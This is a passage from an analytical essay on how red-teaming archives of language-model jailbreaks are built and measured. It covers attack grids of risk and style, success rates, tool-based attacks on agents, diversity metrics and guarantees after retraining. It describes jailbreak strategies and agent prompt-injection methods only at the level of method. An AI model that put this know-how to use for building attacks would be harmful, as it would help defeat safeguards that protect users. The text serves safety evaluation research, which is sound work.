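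A missing category or axis can also show up as prompts that look the same across many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the filter on near-copies, the success rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 92% to 99%, but the wording became far more repetitive, with self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79. They note that near-identical prompts help to find a failure that does not depend on the category, but make the archive much less diverse.

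If one pattern works for fraud, hacking and self-harm, and in several styles, something other than risk and style probably explains its success. The model may have a weakness along an axis that nobody has named. The filter discards some of the evidence for this to keep the wording varied. Logging the rejected candidates would preserve that evidence with little effort.

### Three attacks that do not fit

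Some attacks work only because the prompt is very long. Neither axis of the ten-by-ten safety grid measures length, so such a prompt would go under whatever style its text resembled, perhaps role play or technical terms. Rainbow Teaming would probably never produce one, because Samvelyan and colleagues capped generated text at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and the cap apparently applied to the mutator. Even if someone supplied a long starting prompt, the first rewrite would shorten it and remove what made it work. Their cybersecurity grid does have a length axis, but its ten bands run only from 100 to 1,000 characters. The designers would have to extend that axis and raise the cap to include long prompts.

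An attack spread over several turns has a different problem, because each cell in the ten-by-ten grid holds one prompt, which the target answers once. Each message in the attack may be harmless by itself, so if the search stored only the last one, the target would probably give a harmless reply and the attack would count as a failure. Someone could rewrite the conversation as a single prompt, which might then fit under hypotheticals or role play, but that would be a different attack.

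Naming the category does not solve this. Mitra's system has a strategy called multi-turn, which accounted for 28% of the occupied cells. According to the paper, the strategy only frames the prompt as multi-turn, and the program still queries the target once. A reader who saw only the labels would think the archive held multi-turn attacks. RedTWIZ does attack over several turns.

The harm can also lie in the target's actions. A model working as an agent can run commands, send messages or change files, and it may do something dangerous while its written reply is short and polite. Such an attack can be easy to categorize. For example, a prompt that poses as an administrator and gets an agent to break into a computer belongs under hacking and authority manipulation. But the judge compares written responses, so it would detect little harm and prefer almost any elite that had elicited harmful text.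 Mitra leaves tests that observe the target's tool calls to future work.

Adding an eleventh style would not be enough to admit any of these attacks. The mutator's length limit, the practice of storing only single prompts, and the judge's view of the response each exclude some attacks, so the fixed lists of categories only partly determine which attacks an archive can find.

### One distinction on two axes

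A badly drawn grid can also make one kind of attack look like two. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) uses the same general method on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, the latest of them from 2026. Its grid has three axes: six strategies (role play, encoding, authority impersonation, hypothetical framing, multi-turn and direct jailbreak), six encodings (none and five ciphers or respellings), and harm categories from the HarmBench benchmark. Encoding is therefore both one of the strategies and an axis of its own.

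"Encoding" is therefore both a strategy and the name of an axis. When the strategy is encoding and the encoding is none, the label contradicts itself. When the encoding is a cipher instead, the attack is hard to distinguish from a direct request in the same cipher. With seven harm categories, the grid has 6 × 6 × 7 = 252 cells. Of the 42 cells that use the encoding strategy, 7 have the contradictory label and 35 may largely duplicate the cells for direct requests.

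Mitra lists seven harm categories but gives the grid size as 6 × 6 × 8, or 288 cells, which implies eight. The per-category success rates it reports for individual runs, such as 2.8%, 69.4% and 80.6%, are all multiples of 1/36, which fits 36 filled cells per category. The eighth category probably stayed empty. The seven listed categories also overlap, since they include "illegal" alongside cybercrime and copyright.

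The closed-list argument applies more strictly to this grid than to Rainbow Teaming. The system builds its prompts from templates and takes its harmful requests from a fixed pool of 400. This makes its labels reliable, but the search cannot produce a kind of attack that the designer did not write. According to Mitra's earlier paper, the six strategies came from patterns that other researchers had already reported. That paper used prompt length as the third axis, where the Gemma study uses harm category, and its search filled only 36 of 216 cells. All the prompts carried the same placeholder request, so their length depended mostly on the strategy and the encoding.

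In the Gemma study, an attack succeeded if an 8-billion-parameter judge labelled the response harmful and not a refusal. Averaged over three runs, the success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The first version of the paper counted every response that was not a refusal as a success, which gave rates two to three times as high. Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Gemma 3 also had the highest rate when Mitra sent the 400 requests without any search, at 11.3% compared with about 5% for the others. Mitra says that three runs are too few for statistical significance, and a larger judge confirmed only 34 of 46 harmful labels.

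The duplicated cells probably do not explain the order of the models, because all four faced the same grid. They matter more for measuring whether different searches find the same weaknesses. Mitra replayed the archives from the other three generations on Gemma 3 and listed the cells that succeeded. For any two archives, 20% to 35% of the cells on either list were on both. This suggests that each archive had found something different, but the true overlap could be higher, because the calculation treats two nearly identical attacks as different if one is filed under encoding and the other under direct jailbreak.

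### Why someone has to choose

Dropping chosen categories because of such faults, and sorting prompts by similarity instead, still requires a choice. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, published in 1969, shows that similarity itself depends on one. The theorem, named after Andersen's story, implies that without such a choice a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

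Take four prompts. A and B are fraud requests in the form of role play, with similar wording. C is a misspelled request about hacking, and D is a very long prompt about drugs. Suppose that two prompts are alike to the extent that they belong to the same groups, and that any set of prompts may be a group. Four prompts can form $2^4 = 16$ groups, including the empty group and the group of all four. A and B are together in exactly four of them:

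$$\{A,B\},\ \{A,B,C\},\ \{A,B,D\},\ \{A,B,C,D\}$$

A and D are also together in exactly four:

$$\{A,D\},\ \{A,B,D\},\ \{A,C,D\},\ \{A,B,C,D\}$$

Every pair of prompts shares the same number of groups, because each of the other two prompts can be in or out of a group that contains the pair, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. With $n$ prompts, any pair shares $2^{n-2}$ groups, a quarter of the $2^n$ total. By this measure, A is as similar to D as it is to B.

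An axis divides prompts into groups that do not overlap. Four prompts can be divided in 15 ways, and any two of them share a group in exactly 5. So if every possible axis counts equally, there is no more reason to put one pair in the same cell than another. Prompts A and B seem closer only because most people care more about risk and wording than about arbitrary groupings.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), where he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" (quoted on the blog Evolving Thoughts). He argued that judging similarity means choosing which properties to compare and how much each one matters, and that both choices change with the person and the occasion. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about who owns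 each bag and where it is going. They would sort the same bags differently, and none would be wrong. Similarly, a lawyer might group attacks by the law the response would help someone break, while an engineer might group them by the change in training that would stop them.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later placed the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue" puzzle under one general theorem. "Grue" is an invented colour word that fits every emerald seen so far as well as "green" does, but leads to a different prediction about later ones.

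Given these arguments, the designers of an archive can't be faulted simply for choosing categories, because no grid is neutral. If they replaced the lists with a learned measure of similarity, the choice of training data and model would still determine what counts as similar.

The theorem doesn't imply that all lists of categories are equally good. It gives every grouping equal weight, whereas a purpose makes some groupings more useful than others. If the purpose is to repair the target model, two attacks belong together when the same training stops both. An experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues is relevant here, although they designed it to show that their prompts make useful training data. They trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, which amounts to 12 examples for each cell. On three held-out archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by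 GPT-4. When they ran the whole search again on the trained model, with the same ten risks and ten styles, the success rate reached 39%.

The model had trained on examples from every cell, but the new search still found prompts that worked in more than a third of the cells. Some of these prompts must have differed from the training examples in ways that mattered for the repair but that neither axis captured, so the grid could not record a new wording in a known cell as new.

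The need to choose categories also doesn't explain why the lists should stay closed. Watanabe's theorem requires some preference among groupings, but designers can change their preference between runs, as Toh and colleagues did when they gave privacy its own row, or even during a run.

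## What a filled grid shows about a model

Rainbow Teaming's archives against Llama 2-chat 7B held a working attack in about 92 of their 100 cells. A developer would still want to know how many different weaknesses these attacks exploit, since attacks in many cells could exploit the same one, and how safe the model would be after training on all of them.

### One attack under many labels

Samvelyan and colleagues measured repetition in their archives with and without the filter that discards candidates too similar to their parents. The table gives averages over three runs.

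| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, rated by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (shared words and short phrases) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L (longest series of words in the same order) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words as a language model represents them) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio (how far a zip program shrinks the text) | 3.10 | 6.35 |

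Higher values on the last four measures mean a more repetitive archive. The archive without the filter has a higher success rate, but a developer would learn less from it. The risk categories overlap, so a prompt about planning a terrorist attack can fill two cells even though the search has found only one weakness.

The filter only partly solves this problem, because all of these measures compare texts, and two prompts with almost no words in common can work for the same reason. An agent acts through tools, so its actions can be compared too.

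*T-MAP* (2026) makes that comparison. Its targets are agents that use outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give language models tools. The agents were tested in five environments, which were a code runner, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The archive crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles, giving 64 cells. As in Rainbow Teaming, the descriptors are assigned.

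T-MAP gives its mutator more information than Rainbow Teaming does. One language model analyses why the parent prompt succeeded and why the prompt now in the destination cell fell short, and the search records which tool calls have worked after which others. The mutator uses both the analysis and the record to write a new prompt. The judge then rates what the agent did on four levels, from a refusal to a "realised" attack, in which the tool calls completed the harmful action. Each run tried 300 prompts per environment after filling the 64 cells with starting prompts.

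Against GPT-5-mini, 57.8% of the archive's prompts, or about 37 of the 64 cells, were realised attacks, averaged over the five environments. The average number of distinct successful tool sequences, meaning different series of tool calls that completed an attack, was 21.8.

The two figures cover different sets of prompts. The 37 are elites in the finished archive, while the 21.8 comes from every prompt that the search evaluated, including those it later discarded. The elites can therefore have used at most 21.8 sequences between them, and probably used fewer. So on average at least 15 of the 37 cells held an attack that repeated the tool sequence of another cell. In the code environment, there were 36 realised cells and 17 sequences, which leaves at least 19 repeats. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different averages, 58.4% and 23.9.)

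More filled cells did not reliably mean more kinds of attack. When T-MAP used other models to write the attacks in the code environment, GLM-5.1 realised 15 cells with 3 distinct sequences, while Gemma 4 31B realised 12 cells with 7. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the size of the gap may be partly luck. Removing the record of past tool calls also affected the two counts differently. Over all five environments, the search realised about 8 fewer cells without it but found only 2.5 fewer sequences.

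Tool sequences are also a rough measure. The definition appears to compare the order of the calls and ignore their contents, so an agent that searches a mailbox and then sends a message produces the same sequence whether it is leaking a contract or spreading a false rumour. An unnecessary extra call also makes an old attack count as new. The judge's ratings are fairly reliable, since they correlated at 0.83 with those of human annotators on 96 samples. When the judge and the annotators disagreed about the top level, the judge was usually stricter.

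The paper warns that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, because an attacker could fill most of the grid by repeating one series of tool calls in different styles. Its results show a milder form of this problem.

### The effective number of attacks

A simple count of distinct attacks treats one that fills half the grid the same as one that fills a single cell. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare a forest where one species makes up half the trees with a forest where the species are balanced. They use an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would be as varied as the real mixture. If $p_i$ is the share of cells that hold attack $i$, the most common version is

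$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose that a single template, lightly reworded, fills 50 of 100 cells, and that the other 50 cells hold unrelated prompts. The template has a share of 0.5 and each of the others a share of 0.01. The sum inside the brackets is

$$0.5\ln 2+50\times 0.01\ln 100\approx 0.35+2.30=2.65$$

and $e^{2.65}$ is about 14. The archive holds 51 distinct attacks, but it is only as varied as one that divides its cells evenly among 14.

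Another version gives even more weight to the dominant attack. If two cells are drawn at random, allowing the same cell twice, the chance that they hold the same attack is $0.5^2+50\times0.01^2=0.255$, and dividing 1 by this gives an effective number of about 3.9. So the archive contains 51, 14 or about 4 attacks, depending on how much common attacks should outweigh rare ones. A developer who wants a list of things to fix should probably use the count of 51. The count of 4 is more useful for judging whether the 100% coverage mostly reflects one weakness.

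*ASPIRE* (2026) applies both ideas to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. It sorts confirmed attacks by consequence, by injection method and by where the agent encountered the instructions. For each of these three groupings, it reports the entropy (the sum in the formula above) divided by its maximum, and the chance that two randomly chosen attacks fall into different categories.

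These measures would be useless if applied to the labels of a filled archive. If every cell of a ten-by-ten grid holds one working attack, each risk category and each style has exactly ten attacks, so the entropy of the labels is at its maximum even if all 100 cells hold the same template. The search spreads the labels evenly by design, so a test of variety has to use a feature the search did not control, such as tool sequences or a grouping of near-duplicates.

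Somebody also has to decide when two attacks count as the same. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it costs to break a model. The estimate uses the effective number of distinct successful attacks, which discounts near-duplicates. The report treats a model that fell to ten different techniques as more exposed than one that fell to ten small variations of a single technique, because an attacker searching at random would find a working attack sooner.

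Tests by Timm and colleagues on current models show how much a raw count of attacks can vary. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Random combinations of known techniques yielded 63 against xAI's Grok 4.5 in 1,000 tries, while combinations chosen by experts yielded 385 in 500. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts had improved attacks on the same weak points rather than found new ones, since random search and the experts did well in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). The correlation shows only that the same domains were weak, not that the same mechanism failed. But the experts also relied on a small set of techniques, which fits the conclusion.

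A simple way to check whether a grid's columns add anything is to measure union coverage, which *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines as the share of test requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks. Suppose a grid has ten harmful requests as rows and ten styles as columns, and each style works on four requests. Forty of the 100 cells hold a success, so the average success rate is 40% regardless of which requests each style breaks. If every style works on the same four requests, union coverage is also 40%, and nine of the ten styles are redundant. If the styles work on different requests, union coverage can reach 100%.

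Rainbow Teaming's experiment with 100 specific requests allows this calculation. Of 1,000 prompts, 66 succeeded, spread over 41 requests, so the average success rate was 6.6% and union coverage was 41%. Trying many prompts clearly mattered for this target, but the published totals do not show whether the styles made the difference or just the number of attempts. The ordinary ten-by-ten archive cannot support the calculation because each cell holds a different request. Tava argues more generally for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

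### Three meanings of coverage

The most careful work on what coverage can guarantee concerns a different kind of system. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning, such as a worked solution to a maths problem. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions or to train other models. An attack edits a correct solution so that its final answer is wrong but its score rises, and the size of that rise is the attack's severity.

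The archive crosses five types of edit with five sizes, which makes 25 cells. One type of edit, for example, adds sentences that pretend to check the work. Shihab and Afrin define three kinds of coverage for a grid of $M$ cells:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search scored at least one valid candidate.
- Exploit coverage is the share in which it found a successful attack, meaning one that raised the score by more than a stated threshold.
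- Repair coverage (their term is robustness coverage) is the share of cells for which, after the model has been retrained, there is a proven upper limit on how severe any attack in the cell can be.

Published coverage figures for jailbreak archives often count the kinds of prompt written, whether or not the prompts worked. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* divides the number of cells that hold a prompt by the total of 154 (14 risk categories by 11 styles). Its judge models assign each finished prompt to a cell, and an empty cell keeps the first prompt assigned to it even if the target's response was harmless. The reported 27.63% gain in coverage over earlier methods is therefore a gain in kinds of prompt written, and only the QD-score reflects whether they worked. Rainbow Teaming's 92%, however, is in effect exploit coverage, the share of cells with a prompt that works, because every cell of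 its grid holds a prompt.

Exploit coverage can also mislead when the threshold for counting an exploit is too low. Shihab and Afrin counted any rise in the score, however small. On a reward model built on Qwen2.5, the search found attacks in 10 of 25 cells, with a largest gain of 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. On another, from the RLHFlow project, it found hundreds of successful candidates and filled every cell, but the largest gain was 0.005, so the model had almost nothing wrong with it. A jailbreak archive has the same problem if it counts a response as harmful at a low classifier score.

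An empty cell is just as hard to interpret. The search may have made many attempts there or very few, so reports should also include how often it tried each cell. The scorer may also be broken. When Shihab and Afrin ran their search on a third reward model, every score change was exactly zero because their software could not read that model's output. They excluded the result, which would otherwise have looked like perfect robustness. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they say this does not guarantee security and report a minimum cost of breaking each model.

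### What a repaired share of cells guarantees

Suppose a developer retrains the model and can show that some cells are now safe. Let $g(c)$ be the severity of the worst possible attack in cell $c$ before the repair, and $g'(c)$ the same quantity afterwards. The worst possible attack is usually worse than the elite, which is only the worst one found. Let $R$ be the set of repaired cells, $\rho$ their share of the grid, and $\varepsilon$ the proven limit on severity inside them. For the cells outside $R$, let $U$ be the highest severity before the repair, and $\zeta$ the largest increase that the retraining caused by accident. Shihab and Afrin prove that

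$$\max_c g'(c)\le\max\{\varepsilon,\;U+\zeta\}$$

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c g'(c)\le\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)(U+\zeta)$$

and that at most a share $1-\rho$ of the cells can have a severity above $\varepsilon$.

The proof only needs a bound on each cell's severity. A repaired cell has severity at most $\varepsilon$, and any other cell has at most its old severity plus the accidental increase. Taking the maximum over all cells gives the first line, and taking the average gives the second.

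Suppose a developer repairs 90 of 100 cells to a severity of at most 0.05. The other 10 had severities up to 0.8, and the retraining made none of them worse. The average severity is then at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125, and at most 10 cells exceed 0.05. But the upper bound on the worst cell's severity is 0.8, the same as if the developer had repaired only 10 cells and left one with a severity of 0.8 unrepaired.

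Shihab and Afrin show that no formula based only on the share of cells repaired can guarantee a less severe worst case unless every cell is repaired. In their counterexample, all the cells have the same severity and some, but not all, are repaired perfectly. Any cell left unrepaired still has the original maximum severity. A grid with 90% of its cells repaired can therefore have the same worst case as before, rather than one that is a tenth as bad.

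They also illustrate this on an artificial 24-by-24 grid (576 cells). They assigned the severities themselves, with a few high peaks among many low cells, and scaled them so the worst was 1. MAP-Elites then explored the grid by moving one cell at a time. Any cell it reached counted as repaired, down to a severity of 0.0167.

| Evaluations | Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
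| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

Between 55% and 82% coverage, the repairs did not reduce the worst severity. At 96%, with about 23 cells left, it was still 0.616. The tempting rule would have predicted about 0.057, less than a tenth of that. Even the last cell had a severity of 0.149.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it, because it assumed perfect repair and used invented severities. A search that targeted the most severe cells first would reduce the worst case sooner, but a developer with an unfilled grid does not know which cells those are.

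### A guarantee based on distance

To limit the worst case, Shihab and Afrin replace the count of cells with distances between attacks. Let $d$ measure how far apart two attacks are, and let $B$ be the finite set of attacks the developer has checked. The covering radius $r(B)$ is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest checked one, so it is small only if every possible attack is close to a checked one.

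The other ingredient is a Lipschitz condition, which says that severity cannot change faster than a fixed rate $L$ as one attack turns into another. If two attacks are a distance of 0.1 apart and $L$ is 2, their severities differ by at most 0.2. Then, if every checked attack has a severity of at most $\varepsilon$ after the repair,

$$\text{severity of any attack}\;\le\;\varepsilon+L\,r(B)$$

Any attack lies within $r(B)$ of a checked attack. The checked attack has severity at most $\varepsilon$, and the two severities differ by at most $L\,r(B)$, so the severity of any attack is at most $\varepsilon + L\,r(B)$.

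Shihab and Afrin apply the formula to their Qwen archive, warning that the result is a diagnostic and not a real guarantee. They count two cells as at least 1 apart if they use different types of edit. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and an estimated $L$ of 0.46, the limit is 0.48 whether the developer checks the top 5 cells or the top 20. The covering radius depends on the cell farthest from any checked one, and in both cases at least one type of edit is completely unchecked, leaving its cells 1 away from the nearest checked cell. The limit drops to 0.02 only when the developer checks all 25.

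They list many reasons for caution. $L$ is the steepest change they observed, so the true value may be higher. A cell where the search found nothing counts as zero, although a failed search doesn't prove that the true value is zero. The theorem needs distances between complete attacks, including the maths problem that each one edits, but they measured distances between cells.

### What carries over to jailbreak grids

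If developers repair 99 of 100 jailbreak cells, the last one can still contain an attack as bad as any that worked on the model at the start. A high coverage figure for a jailbreak archive can therefore never by itself limit how bad the worst remaining attack could be. This is true of any grid and does not depend on facts about reward models.

The inputs are harder to obtain. Shihab and Afrin can check with a program whether the answer is wrong, and they can read the rise in the score directly. Rainbow Teaming's fitness measures only how confident Llama Guard is that a response is unsafe, so a crude insult can score 0.99 while a subtle but dangerous set of instructions may score 0.6. Until somebody rates how bad the responses are, "the worst remaining cell" of such a grid has no clear meaning. T-MAP's four levels have the same limitation, because they measure how completely the agent carried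 out an attack and not how much harm it did.

Rainbow Teaming's labels are also less reliable than those in the reward-model study, where a program applies an edit of a known type and size, so the label is correct by construction. If prompts are wrongly labeled as fraud with misspellings, a developer could train the model against something else and still count that cell as repaired.

Proving a limit that holds for a whole cell seems infeasible. The cell for fraud and role play contains every fraud request that could be phrased as role play. Retesting the model and finding nothing is evidence, but it proves nothing about untried prompts. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge this problem in their much simpler grid, where two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning.

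The Lipschitz condition probably fails badly for chat models, which can refuse one prompt and answer a close copy of it. If the two prompts are 0.01 apart and the severity jumps from 0 to 1, then $L$ is at least 100. With a covering radius of 0.05, the formula's upper bound on severity is then above 5, which rules nothing out because the scale stops at 1. The radius also can't be known while attacks of kinds outside the grid remain possible.

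Averaging harm over the cells gives the expected harm only if attackers are equally likely to choose any cell. Real attackers share what works, so they concentrate on the same cell. Shihab and Afrin give a version of their formula that weights each cell by how likely an attack there is, but nobody knows the weights for jailbreaks, and they would change as soon as a new trick spread.

### Estimating what the search has not found

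Software testing offers a different kind of claim, about how likely the next test is to find something new. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats a fuzzing campaign like a biologist's survey, with each input as a captured animal and each distinct program behaviour as a species. It can then use an estimator developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, in which the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far.

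Suppose a red team collects 500 working attacks from a fixed attacker model and sorts them into kinds, and 20 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next working attack is of a new kind is 20/500, or 4%, so the team should expect to generate about 25 more before finding one. If no kind had appeared only once, the estimate would be zero. According to *STADS*, when a campaign has found no errors, the same estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that one remains in the fuzzer's search space. For red-teaming, this estimate would be more useful than the share of cells filled, because it describes what continued searching is likely to produce.

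The estimate would not make up for the limits of a closed grid, though, because it covers only attacks that this attacker model can write. It also assumes that the samples come from a fixed source, whereas an archive search changes its parent prompts with every success and steers towards weak cells. To meet that assumption, the team would have to stop the search and sample from a frozen attacker.

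The estimate also depends on what counts as a species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts the method to machine-learning systems in use, calls this definition a key step. Narrower species capture more of what matters but leave fewer examples of each. If the red team treats each cell of a ten-by-ten grid as a species and sees every cell at least twice, the estimated chance of something new is zero. If it treats every wording as a species, the chance is close to 100%. Neither figure helps a developer, who needs species of intermediate breadth.

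### Training on the archive and attacking again

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the most direct test of how useful an archive is to a developer. They retrained Llama 2-chat 7B on 12 of their archives, using safe refusals written by the larger Llama 2-chat 70B. They then evaluated the retrained model using the 300 prompts in three held-out archives, a new search on the same grid, a second rater, and PAIR, an outside attack method.

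| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out archives, rated by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out archives, rated by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| New Rainbow Teaming search, same grid | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR on the requests in JailbreakBench, rated by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |

The 0.3% is about one held-out prompt in 300, and it shows that the model learned something more general than the 1,200 exact prompts it trained on. But the held-out prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, with the same mutator, lists and original target. They are also old attacks, because the search selected them for working on the model as it was before this training.

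The 39% is the better estimate of how often an attacker would succeed, because the new search could adapt to the retrained model. Shihab and Afrin treat a cell as provisionally repaired only if a fresh search fails there. By that standard, training on every cell repaired about 61 of the 100, while a developer relying on the held-out prompts would have counted nearly all of them as repaired. Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of searching and training to lower the rate further, but they did not run any.

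PAIR provides the only evidence from outside the grid. It has no archive and no list of styles, so its drop to zero suggests that the training did more than teach the model to recognise Rainbow Teaming's prompts. However, PAIR rarely broke the model even before the training, so its later failure is weak evidence about which vulnerabilities remained. In the earlier comparison, it had 14 successes covering 11 of the 100 requests, so the 14% seems to be the number of successes divided by the number of requests. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than one percentage point, and a helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513, so the model had not become safe merely by losing its abilities.

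None of these figures isolates the effect of the archive's variety, because the team didn't train another copy of the model on an equal number of attacks found without the grid. Shihab and Afrin did run such controls on their reward model. Before the repair, their search found successful attacks on 8 of 54 test problems. Training the reward model on attacks from the archive reduced that number to between 2 and 4, depending on the run. Training on randomly chosen attacks, on attacks from every cell in turn, or on only the strongest attacks each reduced it to 2. Training on correct solutions alone left it at 8. They attribute the repair to training on attacks in general and don't claim that the archive is a better source of data.

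Random search was also at least as good at finding attacks in their grid, succeeding in 48% of the cells compared with 40% for MAP-Elites. With 25 cells and 45 tries per problem, it was easy to try everything. A jailbreak cell has too many possible prompts to try them all, and Rainbow Teaming beat its own baseline that wrote every prompt from scratch, so the search result may not transfer to jailbreaks. The training result is harder to dismiss. If it also holds for chat models, much of the drop from 92% to 0.3% would have happened with any large collection of working attacks.

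The repairs on the reward model also reduced the frequency of successful attacks more than their severity. The share of problems with a successful attack fell by half or more, while the severity of the worst attack fell by between a third and a half, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Samvelyan and colleagues report no comparable figure for the attacks that made up their 39%. They also did not search the retrained model with a different set of axes, which would have shown whether the training had fixed weaknesses beyond the cells defined by their lists.

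## How to tell wider coverage from new names

Searching the repaired Llama 2 model again on different axes would have tested the repair only if the new axes drew different distinctions from the old ones. The same question arises whenever someone replaces a hand-written list with another list or with machine-generated labels. New labels can relate to old ones in four ways.

Renaming changes a category's title but keeps the same prompts in it, as when "fraud" becomes "financial deception". Subdividing splits a category into smaller ones, such as fraud into investment scams and identity theft. Cross-cutting sorts prompts by a feature the old categories ignore, such as length when the old categories are risks, so that each new category draws prompts from every old one. Extending adds a category for attacks that fit none of the old ones, such as conversations over several turns when the old categories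 cover only single prompts.

Subdividing and cross-cutting can be useful because they give separate cells to attacks that used to compete for one. But only extending makes room for attacks that had no proper place before. A single revision can also combine these changes. Toh and colleagues' revision of Rainbow Teaming's risk list merged some rows, the reverse of subdividing, and extended the list by adding privacy.

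### A test in bits

Take 100 successful attacks, 25 in each of four old categories, and label all of them again with the new descriptor. The conditional entropy H(new|old) is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that somebody who knows an attack's old label must still ask, on average, to learn its new one:

$$H(\text{new}\mid\text{old})=-\sum_{o}p(o)\sum_{n}p(n\mid o)\log_2 p(n\mid o)$$

Here $p(o)$ is the share of attacks with the old label $o$, and $p(n\mid o)$ is the share of those attacks that receive the new label $n$. H(new|old) uses the same sum as the effective number of attacks, computed inside each old category and then averaged. The logarithms are to base 2, so the unit is bits. H(old|new) measures how much of the old distinction the new labels lose.

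| New descriptor | H(new\|old) | H(old\|new) |
|---|---|---|
| Renames all four categories | 0 | 0 |
| Splits each category in two | 1 | 0 |
| Merges the categories into two pairs | 0 | 1 |
| Two-way label unrelated to the old ones | 1 | 2 |

Under renaming, either label determines the other. After the split, the new label still determines the old one, but someone who knows only that an attack is fraud needs one yes-or-no question to find which half it belongs to (more precisely, 0.999 bits, because a group of 25 splits into 12 and 13). The unrelated label puts half of each old category on each side, so knowing the side doesn't help to guess the old category, and finding it among four equally likely categories still takes two questions.

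The high entropies in both directions in the last row show that the new labels are independent of the old ones. The new labels may capture a distinction that the old list missed completely, but meaningless labels would also be independent of the old ones. Labeling each attack heads or tails by coin toss would again give entropies close to 1 and 2.

Careless labelling can also look like novelty in this test. Suppose the new list only renames the old one, but a rater misplaces a tenth of the attacks, spread evenly over the wrong categories. Both entropies are then about 0.63 bits instead of 0. To estimate this noise floor, raters can apply the old list twice and compute the entropy between the two attempts.

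The test also needs many attacks per group. If an archive has only one prompt per cell, the cell identifies the prompt, so the entropy of any new label given the cell is 0, and every new descriptor looks like a renaming or merger of existing cells. The archives of Dang and colleagues have about 104 prompts per cell, which would be enough for the test. An archive like Rainbow Teaming's supports the test only on one axis at a time, where each category has ten prompts.

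The entropies do not measure extension. When an attack fits no old category, a rater must either force it into one or label it "none of these". If the new descriptor then gives exactly the "none of these" attacks a category of their own, both entropies are 0, just as for renaming. The evidence for extension is a separate count of the working attacks that raters label "none of these".

### Two checks on a new label

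The first check is whether independent raters agree. Two people who read the same definitions and label the same attacks separately should mostly choose the same labels. Chance inflates raw agreement when the list of categories is short, since two people labeling by coin toss agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. If two raters agree on 90 of 100 attacks and chance would give 50, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Coin tossers get a kappa of about 0, so they fail the check.

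Agreement is harder to reach when the categories overlap. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents against instructions hidden in the material they read, criticises two published lists of attack techniques for such overlap, including one from the US standards institute NIST. Many attacks also use several techniques at once. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has GPT-4o label each attack with only its dominant strategy, which simplifies the arithmetic but discards the attack's other strategies.

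The second check is whether the distinction matters to the target model, since raters would also agree perfectly on whether a prompt has an even number of words. For example, a new label might divide role play into prompts that invent a fictional character and prompts that cast the model as a real professional. The developer can train one copy of the target to refuse the first group and another to refuse the second, then attack both copies with fresh prompts from each group. If the first copy refuses the fictional-character prompts but still complies with the professional ones, the developer has two weaknesses to fix. If it refuses both, one repair was enough and the label is of little use for repairs. If it refuses neither, the training failed and the experiment is inconclusive. Groups assigned by coin toss would also fail this check, because training on one group would work just as well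 on the other.

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of this check to score a whole method. One language model is trained to write attack strategies, and another applies them to particular harmful requests. The researchers defend the target against the strategies found in a first round, attack it again and report the new success rate as a measure of diversity. Against Vicuna 7B, their method's success rate fell only from 56.4% to 46.8%. The rate for an attacker trained to imitate earlier successful strategies fell from 36.9% to 5.2%, so its strategies were probably similar to one another.

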